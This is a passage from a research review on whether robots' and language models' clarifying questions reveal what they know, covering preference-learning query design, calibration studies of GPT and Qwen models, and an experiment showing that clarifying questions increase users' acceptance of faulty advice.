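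The explanation also changes how the robot calculates information gain. Merker and colleagues assume that a person who has heard it will judge the motions only by the feature it names, so the formula leaves out all the others. The motions can then differ in those other features without affecting the gain. An owner who missed the explanation might find these questions even more misleading than ordinary informative ones. And some people who heard it were reluctant to ignore the other features. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked weighing them all.

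In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) call the gap between what a teacher thinks a robot knows and what it does know *teacher-model drift*. In their study, 101 participants taught a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The participants chose the examples, and the gap arose because a second teacher, whose lessons they couldn't see, was also teaching the robot. In some rounds the robot first showed them something it had learned, choosing whatever would best correct its estimate of what they believed about it.

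The robot's final belief was closer to the right arrangement when it made these corrections than when it showed nothing (by 0.30 standard deviations) or only summarised its belief (by 0.24), though both effects were small. The corrections also led participants' own lessons to contribute more than showing nothing did, but not significantly more than the summary did. People do seem to teach the robot less well when they misunderstand it, but correcting the misunderstanding helped only a little in this task.

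People may not notice when such a correction helps them. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew, and spoke up when it detected a mistake in that belief. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to learn a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about the cards' fill. With this version, teachers chose more informative cards and rated the feedback as more useful, but they were no more confident that they understood what the learner knew.

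None of these newer studies repeats the Sort task, so its result is still based on ten people. They also leave open whether a series of clear questions gives people a clear idea of what the robot knows. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared household robots that asked about a person's belongings with one that left the person to decide what to teach. When the robot asked, people felt less need to keep track of what it didn't know. But one participant could answer each question and still couldn't tell whether the robot had overlooked the things it never asked about or didn't need them.

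## Can a machine choose questions that both teach it and show what it has learned?

When a robot chooses its questions only to learn as fast as possible, its owner may have little idea of what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues tried to solve this without giving the robot a screen or a voice. They changed how the robot scores possible questions, adding points for those that would give the owner an accurate idea of what the robot knows.

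### One score for two goals

The robot gives each possible question Q the score

score(Q) = IG(Q) + λ × P(z* | last k questions, including Q)

and asks the one with the highest score. IG(Q) is the information gain. The true summary of what the robot has learned is z*, and P is the probability that the owner would give to this summary after seeing Q. The robot can't observe that probability, so it estimates it with the observer model, which assumes that owners expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned. The designer chooses λ. When λ is 0, the robot asks purely informative questions, and when λ is very large, it asks purely revealing ones.

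When the dish robot is unsure only of height, its most informative question is the misleading one described earlier, in which only the low motion stacks the plates. In Habibian and colleagues' example of a purely revealing question, both motions stack the plates, but one starts low and rises while the other starts high and comes down. The owner can see that the robot is unsure of height, but both motions have the same average height, so the answer teaches the robot nothing. The combined score favours a question in which one motion stays low and the other starts high but comes down in time to stack. These motions differ in average height, so the answer teaches the robot about height, and both show the owner that the robot can stack.

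The revealing example doesn't quite follow from the observer model. If the robot measures each motion by its average height, these two motions have no spread in height, which under the model would be a sign that the robot is sure of the height. The weakness of a purely revealing robot is that its score doesn't take the answer into account, so it can keep asking a question whose answer it could already predict, as long as the question gives the owner the right impression.

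The figures from the earlier dish examples show how the combined score works. The robot thinks the owner is equally likely to want the dishes carried low or high. The robot is unsure only about height, but the owner starts out thinking there is an even chance that it is also unsure about stacking.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Owner's probability for the truth | Score when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
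| Wide height difference, only the low motion stacks | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Moderate height difference, both motions stack | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.3 |

The robot gives up about a tenth of a bit of information to raise the probability the owner assigns to the truth from 38% to 62%. It will do this whenever λ is above about 0.44. Bits and an owner's understanding have no natural common scale, so the designer has to decide how much each matters. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting with λ at 1 and assuming that the owner remembers at least the last three questions.

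### Why the questions change as the robot learns

Habibian and colleagues also offer a proof that a robot with this score will move towards purely revealing questions. They assume that the owner's preferences stay the same and that the owner always picks the motion they prefer. As the robot learns, it has less left to find out, so the information gain of every question falls towards zero. Eventually the questions differ only in how well they show the owner what the robot knows.

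The same thing happens if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. In the earlier example, where the owner picks the wrong motion one time in ten, the first answer gives the robot 0.53 bits of information. A second answer to the same question adds 0.21 bits, and a third adds 0.12. These gains can never total more than the 1 bit of uncertainty the robot started with.

The proof also requires the information gained from each question to fade over time. Preferences lie on a continuous scale, so there is no limit to how precisely a robot could know them. In Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis, a learner that gets perfectly reliable answers gains a full bit whenever its question splits the remaining possibilities in half. If it could always find such a question, the gain would never shrink. In practice the gain should fade, because a real arm has a limited number of motions to show and robots usually allow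 for some error in the answers.

The guarantee also fails if the owner changes their mind. A robot that has learned to carry the plates low will mostly show low motions. An owner who now wants the plates higher can see that the robot is out of date, but choosing between two low motions is a slow way to correct it.

### What happened with simulated users

Habibian and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated users with randomly chosen preferences. In one setting, a robot arm learned the same three preferences as in the online study. In the other, a self-driving car learned how fast to drive, how far to keep from obstacles and how closely to follow the middle of the lane. Each user answered 20 questions.

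The robot learned no faster from revealing questions than from random ones, and informative questions were no better than random ones at showing these users what it had learned. When the robot chose questions by the combined score, it learned about as fast as it did with purely informative questions, and users understood it about as well as they did with purely revealing ones.

The improvement in understanding is partly a result of the setup, since these users followed the observer model that the robot used to choose its questions. The result for learning speed is more useful, because the users' answers came from a separate model of how people choose between options. It suggests that a robot can avoid misleading questions without learning much more slowly. However, the extra clarity may sometimes make the robot learn less well. In the simulations by Dennler and colleagues, the robot that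 showed users better motions learned their preferences slightly less accurately.

Simulated users could also answer "I don't know", which they did more often when two motions suited them about equally. They seldom gave this answer to revealing questions. So when revealing questions taught the robot little, it was probably because the robot could already predict the answers, not because the motions were too similar to tell apart.

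The exact settings mattered less than how many questions users remembered. Even with λ at 0.5, users understood the robot better than when it asked purely informative questions. Users who considered only the latest question understood the robot no better as it asked more, but those who remembered the last three understood it about as well as they did the purely revealing robot.

### What happened with people

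In the first in-person study, ten people taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target on a table and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task once to a robot that chose questions only for the information it would gain and once to a robot that used the combined score, without being told which was which. After asking eight questions, the robot performed the task as it had learned to.

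People found the combined questions easier to answer, more focused on particular parts of the task and more revealing of what the robot had learned (p below .01 for each). They rated the two robots' final behaviour about equally, with no significant difference. The statistical tests seem to treat several ratings from each person as independent, so the p-values may overstate how certain the results are, given only ten participants.

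Habibian and colleagues also measured how far the motions in each question were from the motion the robot finally learned. With the combined score, this distance shrank over the eight questions, as the proof predicts, whereas the informative robot often kept showing motions unlike anything it would do itself.

A more practical test is whether people know when to stop teaching. In the *Stack* task, ten other people taught the arm to put away dishes and could end the lesson after any question, up to twelve. By the researchers' measure, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With the informative robot, everyone answered all twelve questions and nobody chose to put it to work. With the combined robot, people stopped after about six. One participant kept changing their preferences, which made it unclear when the robot they were teaching was ready.

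People who taught the combined robot still answered a few more questions than necessary, but they skipped about half of the lesson. This doesn't establish that they understood exactly what the robot knew. The motions it asked about looked more and more like the finished job, and people may have stopped when both motions in a question looked good. That would be a sensible rule for a robot that had learned correctly, as this one had. A harder test would check whether people also put robots to work when they were still unsure about something that rarely showed in their motions.

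Another useful comparison for the combined robot would be a robot that asks informative questions and then performs the task whenever the owner wants to check. An owner who can watch the robot put away the dishes may not need revealing questions to decide when to stop. But a single performance doesn't show how sure the robot is. A robot that is undecided about height might carry the plates low one day and high the next.

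### Gestures and other signals

A robot can also use a separate signal to show what information it needs. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010) with Simon, a humanoid robot that learned to recognise simple pictures made of two paper shapes. A snowman, for example, was a small circle above a large one. People arranged two shapes in front of Simon and said whether they made a snowman. Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far and asked about a pair on which those rules disagreed most.

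Simon asked to replace one of the two shapes on the table by pointing at it, looking at the group of shapes that contained the replacement it wanted, and lighting up its ears in the replacement's colour. For example, if it pointed at the lower shape, looked at the small circles and lit its ears red, it was asking to see a small red circle there.

Seven of the nine people in this pilot study taught the version that asked questions. Five of the seven didn't recognise the gestures as questions about particular shapes. One interpretation was that the red ears meant Simon was angry. The other two worked out what Simon was asking. One followed every suggestion and taught Simon all four pictures perfectly, while the other only understood at the third picture and taught the last two perfectly.

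The five who misunderstood the gestures took 32 minutes on average, compared with about 22 for everyone else. About 30% of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% for the two people whose robot asked no questions. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Chao and colleagues plausibly suggest that people with no questions to rely on worked through the shapes systematically, while those who saw puzzling gestures left Simon to keep track. If so, people can teach less efficiently when they misunderstand a robot's gestures than when it makes none.

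The teachers were also poor judges of what Simon had learned. Apart from the person who followed every suggestion, their estimates were unrelated to its accuracy, and some thought it had half learned a picture that it knew perfectly.

Even the two people who understood the questions wanted more control over the lesson. A follow-up, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), compared rules for when a robot should ask, including one where it asked at every turn. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* reports that people disliked the constant questions and that the researchers suggested letting the teacher decide when the robot may ask. The dish robot's combined score includes no penalty for taking up the owner's time, so a robot that has learned everything could keep asking questions just to show what it knows. In the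 Stack task, people solved this by ending the lesson.

In their later review of how robots communicate their learning, Habibian and colleagues distinguish *implicit* communication, where people learn about the robot by watching what it does, from *explicit* communication, where the robot gives a separate signal. The dish robot's questions are implicit, while a screen that highlights the places an arm has learned to reach is explicit. People can feel implicit signals as well as see them. One project in the review fitted people with a robotic leg brace that tried different ways of walking and asked which they preferred, so they could feel how it was adapting to them.

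The review ends with a case study in which people taught a robot arm by guiding it by hand while it used several kinds of signals to show what it had learned. Habibian and colleagues conclude that this feedback improved the interaction for both the person and the robot. The case study suggests that it helps to show people what a robot has learned. But people gave demonstrations instead of answering questions, so the study doesn't measure how much a robot's choice of questions contributes.

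### When people answer strategically

An owner who understands what the robot knows may also answer its questions differently. Suppose the owner sees that the robot already knows how to stack plates, and it asks them to choose between a low motion that scatters the plates and a high one that stacks them. They might pick the low motion to show the robot that they prefer it to move low, even though they would hate to see the plates scattered. A robot that treats this answer as their real preference between the two motions will conclude that they care less about stacking than they do.

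In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018), the learner chooses its own questions, and the teacher can influence it only by choosing how to answer. Sometimes the teacher can help most by giving an answer that isn't strictly true. In a word-guessing game, for example, a teacher whose target word is "violin" might say that "theatre" is relevant, because a "yes" should lead the system towards words about music.

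Ten students and researchers played a game like this, answering yes or no when the system asked whether a word was relevant to the target. One version of the system took every answer literally, while the other allowed for the possibility that the person was trying to steer it. People got better results with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

In simulations where the teacher answered literally, a learner did much worse if it assumed every answer was an attempt to steer it. A learner that considered both possibilities did about as well as one that knew which kind of teacher it had. Considering both would also be a sensible precaution for the dish robot, since owners may start to steer it only once they understand how it learns.

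Peltola and colleagues point out that a good teacher has to be able to predict the learner, so making a system easier to understand could also help it learn. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they didn't vary how much of the system's knowledge people could see.

### More preferences, and questions in words

The combined score may work less well when there is more to learn. Habibian and colleagues' simulations involved only three preferences. With ten, the motions would be harder to interpret, and three recent questions might not be enough to show what the robot has learned.

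The score also becomes harder to use. An owner with no idea which of ten preferences the robot has settled would give the true combination a probability of about 0.001. With λ at 1, a question that tripled this probability would add only 0.002 to the score, while an informative question could add almost one bit. The designer would need a much larger λ, or a score that gives credit when the owner gets most of the preferences right.

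Another solution is to show people only what they have wrong, as Mirenzi and Admoni's learner did. The researchers also simulated this method with 10 to 30 features and four teachers taking turns. The table gives the approximate number of rounds the learner took to reach the same accuracy.

| How the learner was taught | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| It asked its own questions | 1.6 | 48 |
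| Teachers chose examples without knowing about the other lessons | 1.1 | 33 |
| Teachers chose examples after a targeted correction | 0.95 | 29 |
| Teachers always knew exactly what the learner knew | 0.8 | 24 |

A general summary of the learner's beliefs helped simulated teachers when there were 10 features, but not when there were 20 or more. This suggests that choosing what to show matters more when there is more to learn. But the simulated teachers took in every correction exactly as the learner expected, and the benefits were small with real people.

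Words can make it much easier to show which preference a question is about. Merker and colleagues' robot names the feature it is unsure of before it shows two motions. In simulated tasks with eight features, four of them irrelevant, the robot first worked out which features people had neglected in their demonstrations, then discarded its conclusions about those features and asked about them. Even without verbal explanations, this improved its performance by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions.

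Naming a feature can also narrow a person's attention too much. When the simulated robot was unsure of only one feature and kept naming it, its performance improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The simulated users were ignoring the other features, so the robot never learned how important the named feature was compared with them. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen its explanations as it learns. In their study with 12 people, the researchers told the robot which feature the person had neglected, so no participant received an explanation that named the wrong one.

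A robot that can use words doesn't have to ask about motions. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes label queries, such as "Is this a good way to carry the plates?", demonstration queries, such as "Can you show me how to carry them?", and feature queries, such as "Does it matter how high I carry them?" The dish robot could ask any of these. From the question about height, the owner can learn what the robot is unsure of without having to compare two arms in motion.

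The robot could also say, "I know where to stack the plates, but how high should I carry them?" The first part shows what the robot has learned, so it can choose whatever question will teach it most. This removes much of the conflict between informative and revealing questions. The designer would need a new observer model, because the one for motions compares averages and spreads, which a sentence doesn't have. Building it would require finding out what people conclude from different wordings, including what they assume about preferences the robot doesn't mention.

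The statement also has to be true. The dish robot stores its belief as probabilities, so a designer can write a fixed sentence for it to fill in with the features it has and hasn't learned. If a system composes its own sentences, what it claims to know or asks about may not reflect what it has learned.

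## Do a language model's questions follow its own uncertainty?

The dish robot stores a belief, and a formula turns that belief into its next question. A language model writes its questions the way it writes everything else, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. So it could ask a question out of habit rather than uncertainty, or guess without asking.

Suppose a user types "Book a table for six." An assistant that replies "Six people, or six o'clock?" is asking a *clarifying question*, one about an unclear or incomplete request before acting on it. The user can treat such questions as a sign of the model's uncertainty if three conditions hold:

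1. The model asks more often when it is less sure.
2. It asks about the thing it is unsure of.
3. It stays silent mainly when it is right.

A model can meet one condition and fail the others. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for six. If the assistant can't decide whether that means six people or six o'clock, but asks whether the user wants to sit outside, it is asking because it is unsure, but about the wrong thing. If it is certain the user means six people, it will book the table without asking, whether or not it is right.

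### Measuring a model's uncertainty

To test these conditions, researchers need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the model's questions. They can give the model the same problem several times and count how often its answers agree. If four answers out of five match, the model counts as 80% confident. This works with any model, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

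A second measure of uncertainty uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Many commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities, and the confidence they imply can be far too high. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average in choices that were right 53% of the time.

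Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases for the model to choose from, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Poelitz and colleagues instead asked for a probability for every option. GPT-4.1's reported confidence averaged 55% for the same choices, so its *calibration*, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, was much better. But a reported probability is text generated in answer to a separate prompt, and it may not reflect what led to the choice. Reported confidence was also hardly better than the token probabilities at telling right choices from wrong ones. With either measure, a right choice had higher confidence than a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

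A single confidence score also doesn't show what the model is unsure about. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a shopping agent may have low confidence because many similar shirts are available, or because the user never mentioned a colour or size. The agent needs to ask the user a question only when details are missing, so Matsnev has agents report the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

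### Do models ask more when they are less sure?

In a *reference game*, one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave three models human-written descriptions, each of one grid of coloured squares out of a set of three. Each model first chose a grid five times without being able to ask questions, and the researchers used these choices to measure its confidence. It then saw the same descriptions and was told to ask a question if it was uncertain. The table covers the roughly 480 rounds that all three models completed.

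| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it couldn't ask | 91% | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence when it couldn't ask | 99% | 91% | 88% |
| Rounds on which it later asked | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Earlier accuracy on those rounds | 71% | 78% | – |
| Earlier confidence on those rounds | 96% | 87% | – |

GPT-5-mini asked about 6% of the easiest grids and 17% of the harder ones, and the rounds it asked about were ones it often got wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about easy and hard grids equally often. Its confidence was only slightly lower on the rounds it asked about, and its accuracy was no lower. On the complete dataset of nearly 12,000 rounds, however, it asked about somewhat harder cases, with an earlier accuracy of 63% compared with 71% overall. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it was given the same instruction and was wrong nearly half the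 time.

Repeated answers may be too crude a measure to show a link between the model's questions and its uncertainty, since five answers allow only four levels of confidence. Ali and colleagues therefore tried token probabilities for the larger Qwen model. Its confidence was 77% on the rounds it asked about and 84% overall, a gap that was slightly wider but still small.

Poelitz and colleagues used a harder game, in which a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI player which of 24 similar puzzle pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the target. The researchers replayed instructions from recorded games to three models, showing the pieces as either images or written descriptions.

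| Model | Asked, images | Asked, text | Wrong when it placed a piece, images | Wrong when it placed a piece, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 33% | 30% |

All three models were less likely to place a piece when their reported probabilities were more spread out. With images, GPT-5's reported uncertainty averaged 1.4 bits on turns when it held back and 0.7 bits when it placed a piece. A player with no idea which of the 24 pieces to choose would have 4.6 bits of uncertainty. The correlations between uncertainty and holding back were modest, from 0.18 for GPT-4.1 with images to 0.39 for GPT-5 with text.

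However, these correlations include every turn on which the model placed nothing, even if it didn't ask a question. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 placed nothing on roughly 10 to 15% of turns but asked questions much less often. The evidence that uncertainty leads to questions, and not just to inaction, is therefore strongest for GPT-5.

A larger experiment found the same link when models could consult an expert instead of the user. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models received 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or give up points for the expert's answer. All seven consulted the expert more often when they were less confident. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, they consulted it on 38 to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about and 0 to 52% of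 the tenth they were most confident about.

But the models' requests for help also depended on things that should have had no effect or the opposite effect. A penalty of 0.1 points for asking, which should have made requests less common, made them 12 to 14 percentage points more common in four of the models. With this penalty, Qwen3-32B asked for help with 84% of the questions it was most confident about, while a model maximising its score would have asked about at most 5% of them. When the penalty was so large that a right answer from the expert scored less than the model's own wrong answer, the seven models still asked 21 to 94% of the time.

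Qwen3-32B would therefore mislead an ideal observer, who takes a question as stronger evidence of uncertainty when asking has a penalty.

### Do they ask about what they are unsure of?

In the puzzle game, nearly all the questions named the piece causing the confusion, and generic expressions of doubt appeared on fewer than 1% of turns. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, including its own. GPT-4.1 asked only about 19 questions in some 550 turns with images, too few to judge.

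Poelitz and colleagues didn't check a question that names two pink spirals against the model's reported probabilities. The question looks informative, but the model might have put most of its probability on a third piece. They have the data to test directly whether the model divides its probability among the pieces a question names.

Ali and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked much less specific questions. One of the researchers read all 116 and judged only 42% relevant to the task. In one case, the speaker had said that the middle square was dark purple, and the model asked which grid the speaker meant. The same researcher then answered each relevant question and responded to each irrelevant one with a clearer description, and the model tried again. Its accuracy on these rounds went from 78% to 74%. If the questions had been about real gaps in what the model knew, the answers should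 have helped, unless the model couldn't use them.

GPT-5-mini could ask much more precise questions. When a speaker described a square as grey, it replied that "None of their bottom-right squares looks plainly grey" and asked about the shade. A listener could tell from this exactly what the difficulty was. This is only one example, though, and the researchers didn't rate GPT-5-mini's other questions.

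### Is a silent model usually right?

The error rates in the puzzle table are from turns on which the model placed a piece. GPT-4.1 was wrong on nearly half of these turns with images, and even GPT-5.5 was wrong on a third.

When GPT-5 doesn't ask a question, a person can conclude little about how difficult the turn is. With images, it asked on 23 of the 103 turns where the AI player in the original game had chosen the wrong piece and on 13 of the 117 where that player had chosen the right one, so a question from GPT-5 is some evidence that the turn is difficult. But the player had also been wrong on 80 of the 184 turns when GPT-5 didn't ask, or 43%, compared with 47% of all the turns. With text, GPT-5 asked almost as often on turns the player had got right as on those it had got wrong.

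The models mostly didn't notice their mistakes. If they had noticed them but not mentioned them, they could have done better by speaking up. Their reported uncertainty was higher for a wrongly placed piece than for a correctly placed one only 55 to 67% of the time. If the models had asked whenever their uncertainty was above its middle value, they would have caught 57 to 68% of the wrong placements but also queried 41 to 48% of the right ones.

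Poelitz and colleagues traced part of the problem to pieces that look alike. When they made the instructions vaguer in steps, from a full description to "Place the next piece", the models reported more uncertainty, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became over 20 percentage points less likely to place a piece with each step. When the researchers instead added look-alikes of the right piece without changing the instruction, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points with each step, but the models reported only slightly more uncertainty and kept placing pieces. They tended to switch to a look-alike, with about as much confidence as they had had in the right piece. Like students who miss gaps in their own knowledge, the models didn't detect their confusion and so couldn't ask about it.

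GPT-5-mini did better in the reference game. It was right on 94% of the rounds it answered, but it had already been right on 91% when it couldn't ask questions. It asked on 13% of rounds, and those rounds included about 42% of the mistakes it would otherwise have made. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions covered about 23% of its mistakes, which is what it would have caught by asking on a random 24% of rounds.

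### How often assistants and agents ask in practice

Chatbots seldom ask for clarification in real conversations. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. People playing the assistant in another dataset also clarified in 2% of turns, so we can conclude little from the low rate alone. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chatbots and only 3% with the human assistants. Although the conversations weren't closely matched and the chatbots are now several generations old, those chatbots often misunderstood users without asking for clarification.

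In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had asked for. Some participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study did much the same when they listed all four drinks instead of asking a question. An answer that covers several interpretations can therefore replace a question, and the user may then not realise that the model was unsure.

Agents that carry out long tasks seem to ask more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

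Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic didn't measure how unsure Claude was when it asked. Complex tasks also involve more decisions that belong to the user, such as which database to use, so Claude could ask more questions on them without being any less sure of anything.

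Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and they suggest that many stops aren't about an unclear request. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing passwords or access for 12%, and getting approval before an action for 11%. An agent that stops to ask for a password may already know how to do the rest of the task.

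### Why asking and uncertainty may come apart

Developers usually train assistants on people's preferences between possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions, because a rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. They instead scored each question by the answer the model gave after a simulated user had replied. Models trained this way were 3% more accurate in deciding when to ask. This shows that the training signal affects when models ask, but not that raters' preference for complete answers caused the original problem. The researchers call that explanation speculation.

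*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives only weak evidence that preference training removes clarifying questions. It compared two versions of a Mistral model replying to people seeking emotional support. The model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its replies after learning from example conversations, and in 16% after further training on preferences. But clarifying questions were almost absent from both versions, at 0.5% and 0.9%, so preference training can't have removed many of them.

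Training can also bring a model's decisions about when to ask closer to what its confidence justifies. You et al. fine-tuned three small models to consult the expert only when it was worth the points. On new questions, the models lost 59 to 87% fewer points through bad decisions about whether to ask. But they also became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where the expert's help was worth the same.

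Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. How closely a model's questions then follow its uncertainty probably depends on the training examples. A model could learn to ask about requests that look ambiguous, whether or not it is unsure of the answer. This is conjecture, but it would fit the puzzle results, in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 held back when the wording was vague but not when the pieces were hard to tell apart.

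The software around a model can also decide when it asks. In Matsnev's agent, the model rates how incomplete the user's request seems, from 0 to 1. If the rating reaches a threshold, the program cancels the model's planned action and asks the user a question. These questions follow the model's reported uncertainty, but a developer can get more of them by lowering the threshold, even if the model is no less sure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used clarifying questions that the researchers had written for the assistant in advance, so those questions carried no information about the model's uncertainty.

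Commercial products mix such rules with the model's own questions. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page lists actions that need the user's permission, including running commands and editing files. These requests depend on the type of action, not on how sure the model is. Anthropic also mentions that Plan Mode, a Claude Code setting, may affect how often it asks. A user who can't tell a permission request from a question the model chose to ask may mistake the request for a sign of doubt.

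### Which conditions hold?

The condition *asking more when less sure* holds loosely for most of the models. The evidence is clearest for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and the seven models that could consult an expert (four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-4-E4B and SmolLM3-3B). Penalties and wording also changed how often those seven asked. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 held back more when they were unsure, but seldom asked. The link between uncertainty and asking was slight for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly asked at all. Claude Code's questions on complex tasks are consistent with the condition but don't test it.

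GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 plausibly ask about what they are unsure of, since they usually named particular pieces, but nobody has compared those pieces with the models' beliefs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed to ask about its own uncertainty more often than it succeeded. GPT-4.1 asked too few questions to judge, and nobody has rated GPT-5-mini's questions.

*Staying silent mainly when right* is the weakest of the three. GPT-5-mini came closest, but in an easy game that it nearly always won. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were wrong on 28% to 47% of the pieces they placed. When they chose a grid instead of asking a question, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was wrong 27% of the time and the 7B version 54%.

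## What do users conclude when an AI assistant asks them to clarify?

Users can't see how sure a model is, so when an assistant asks them to clarify a request, they can judge only from the question and the advice that follows their reply. These questions are an unreliable guide to what information the model lacks. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models recognise ambiguous requests but rarely ask about them. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

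Suppose someone needs a smart lock with a keypad on their door within a week, and a neighbour must be able to get in on eleven days in a row to feed the cat. The assistant asks whether they would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone do it, and they choose to fit it themselves. The assistant then recommends this and mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, so its advice follows the user's preference but misses the deadline.

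### An experiment with faulty advice

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng, Zhu and Ma studied how clarifying questions affect what people do with an assistant's advice. They used this scenario and five others, including a trip to New York and a flat in Chicago. Each of the 180 adults in the study made three decisions, and each decision had three parts. Each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the scenario left open. For the lock, the parts were the lock itself, its installation and the neighbour's access.

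Half of the participants got the assistant's advice straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each about a different part of the decision. Everyone received one correct response and two that each broke one requirement. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't. In the second case, for example, the assistant might ask about the lock and its installation, then arrange seven days of access for eleven days of visits.

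The researchers prepared all the paragraphs in advance, so every response had the same structure and ran to about 200 words. Faulty paragraphs reported their sources accurately, and participants could find the fault just by comparing the advice with the list of requirements beside the chat. In a pilot study with 21 people, however, only six spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources. The researchers instructed participants to judge the advice against the requirements but did not mention errors.

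After reading each response, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

| | Without questions | With questions | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
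| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty responses where the participant's request named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Confidence in using the response unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 | Yes |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who had answered questions read the advice faster even when it was correct (53 seconds compared with 76), so the other group wasn't slower only because they stopped to puzzle over faults. Those who had answered questions may have read faster partly because they had already thought about two of the three parts.

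The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, without making them much better or worse at telling good advice from bad. Without questions, people accepted correct responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. Whether this helps users depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. If 100 of an assistant's 1,000 responses were faulty and people behaved as they did here, asking questions first would lead them to accept about 135 more correct responses and 13 more faulty ones. In the experiment, two thirds of the responses were faulty, so at these rates the questions added more acceptances of faulty responses than of correct ones.

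At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who said they noticed nothing (92%). People may misremember what they noticed once someone has pointed it out, but a vague doubt seems to have rarely led anyone to ask for a change.

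### Faults in the part the assistant asked about

Participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The table also includes the group that was not asked questions.

| | No questions | Asked, but not about the faulty part | Asked about the faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
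| Accepted the whole response unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 43% | 37% |

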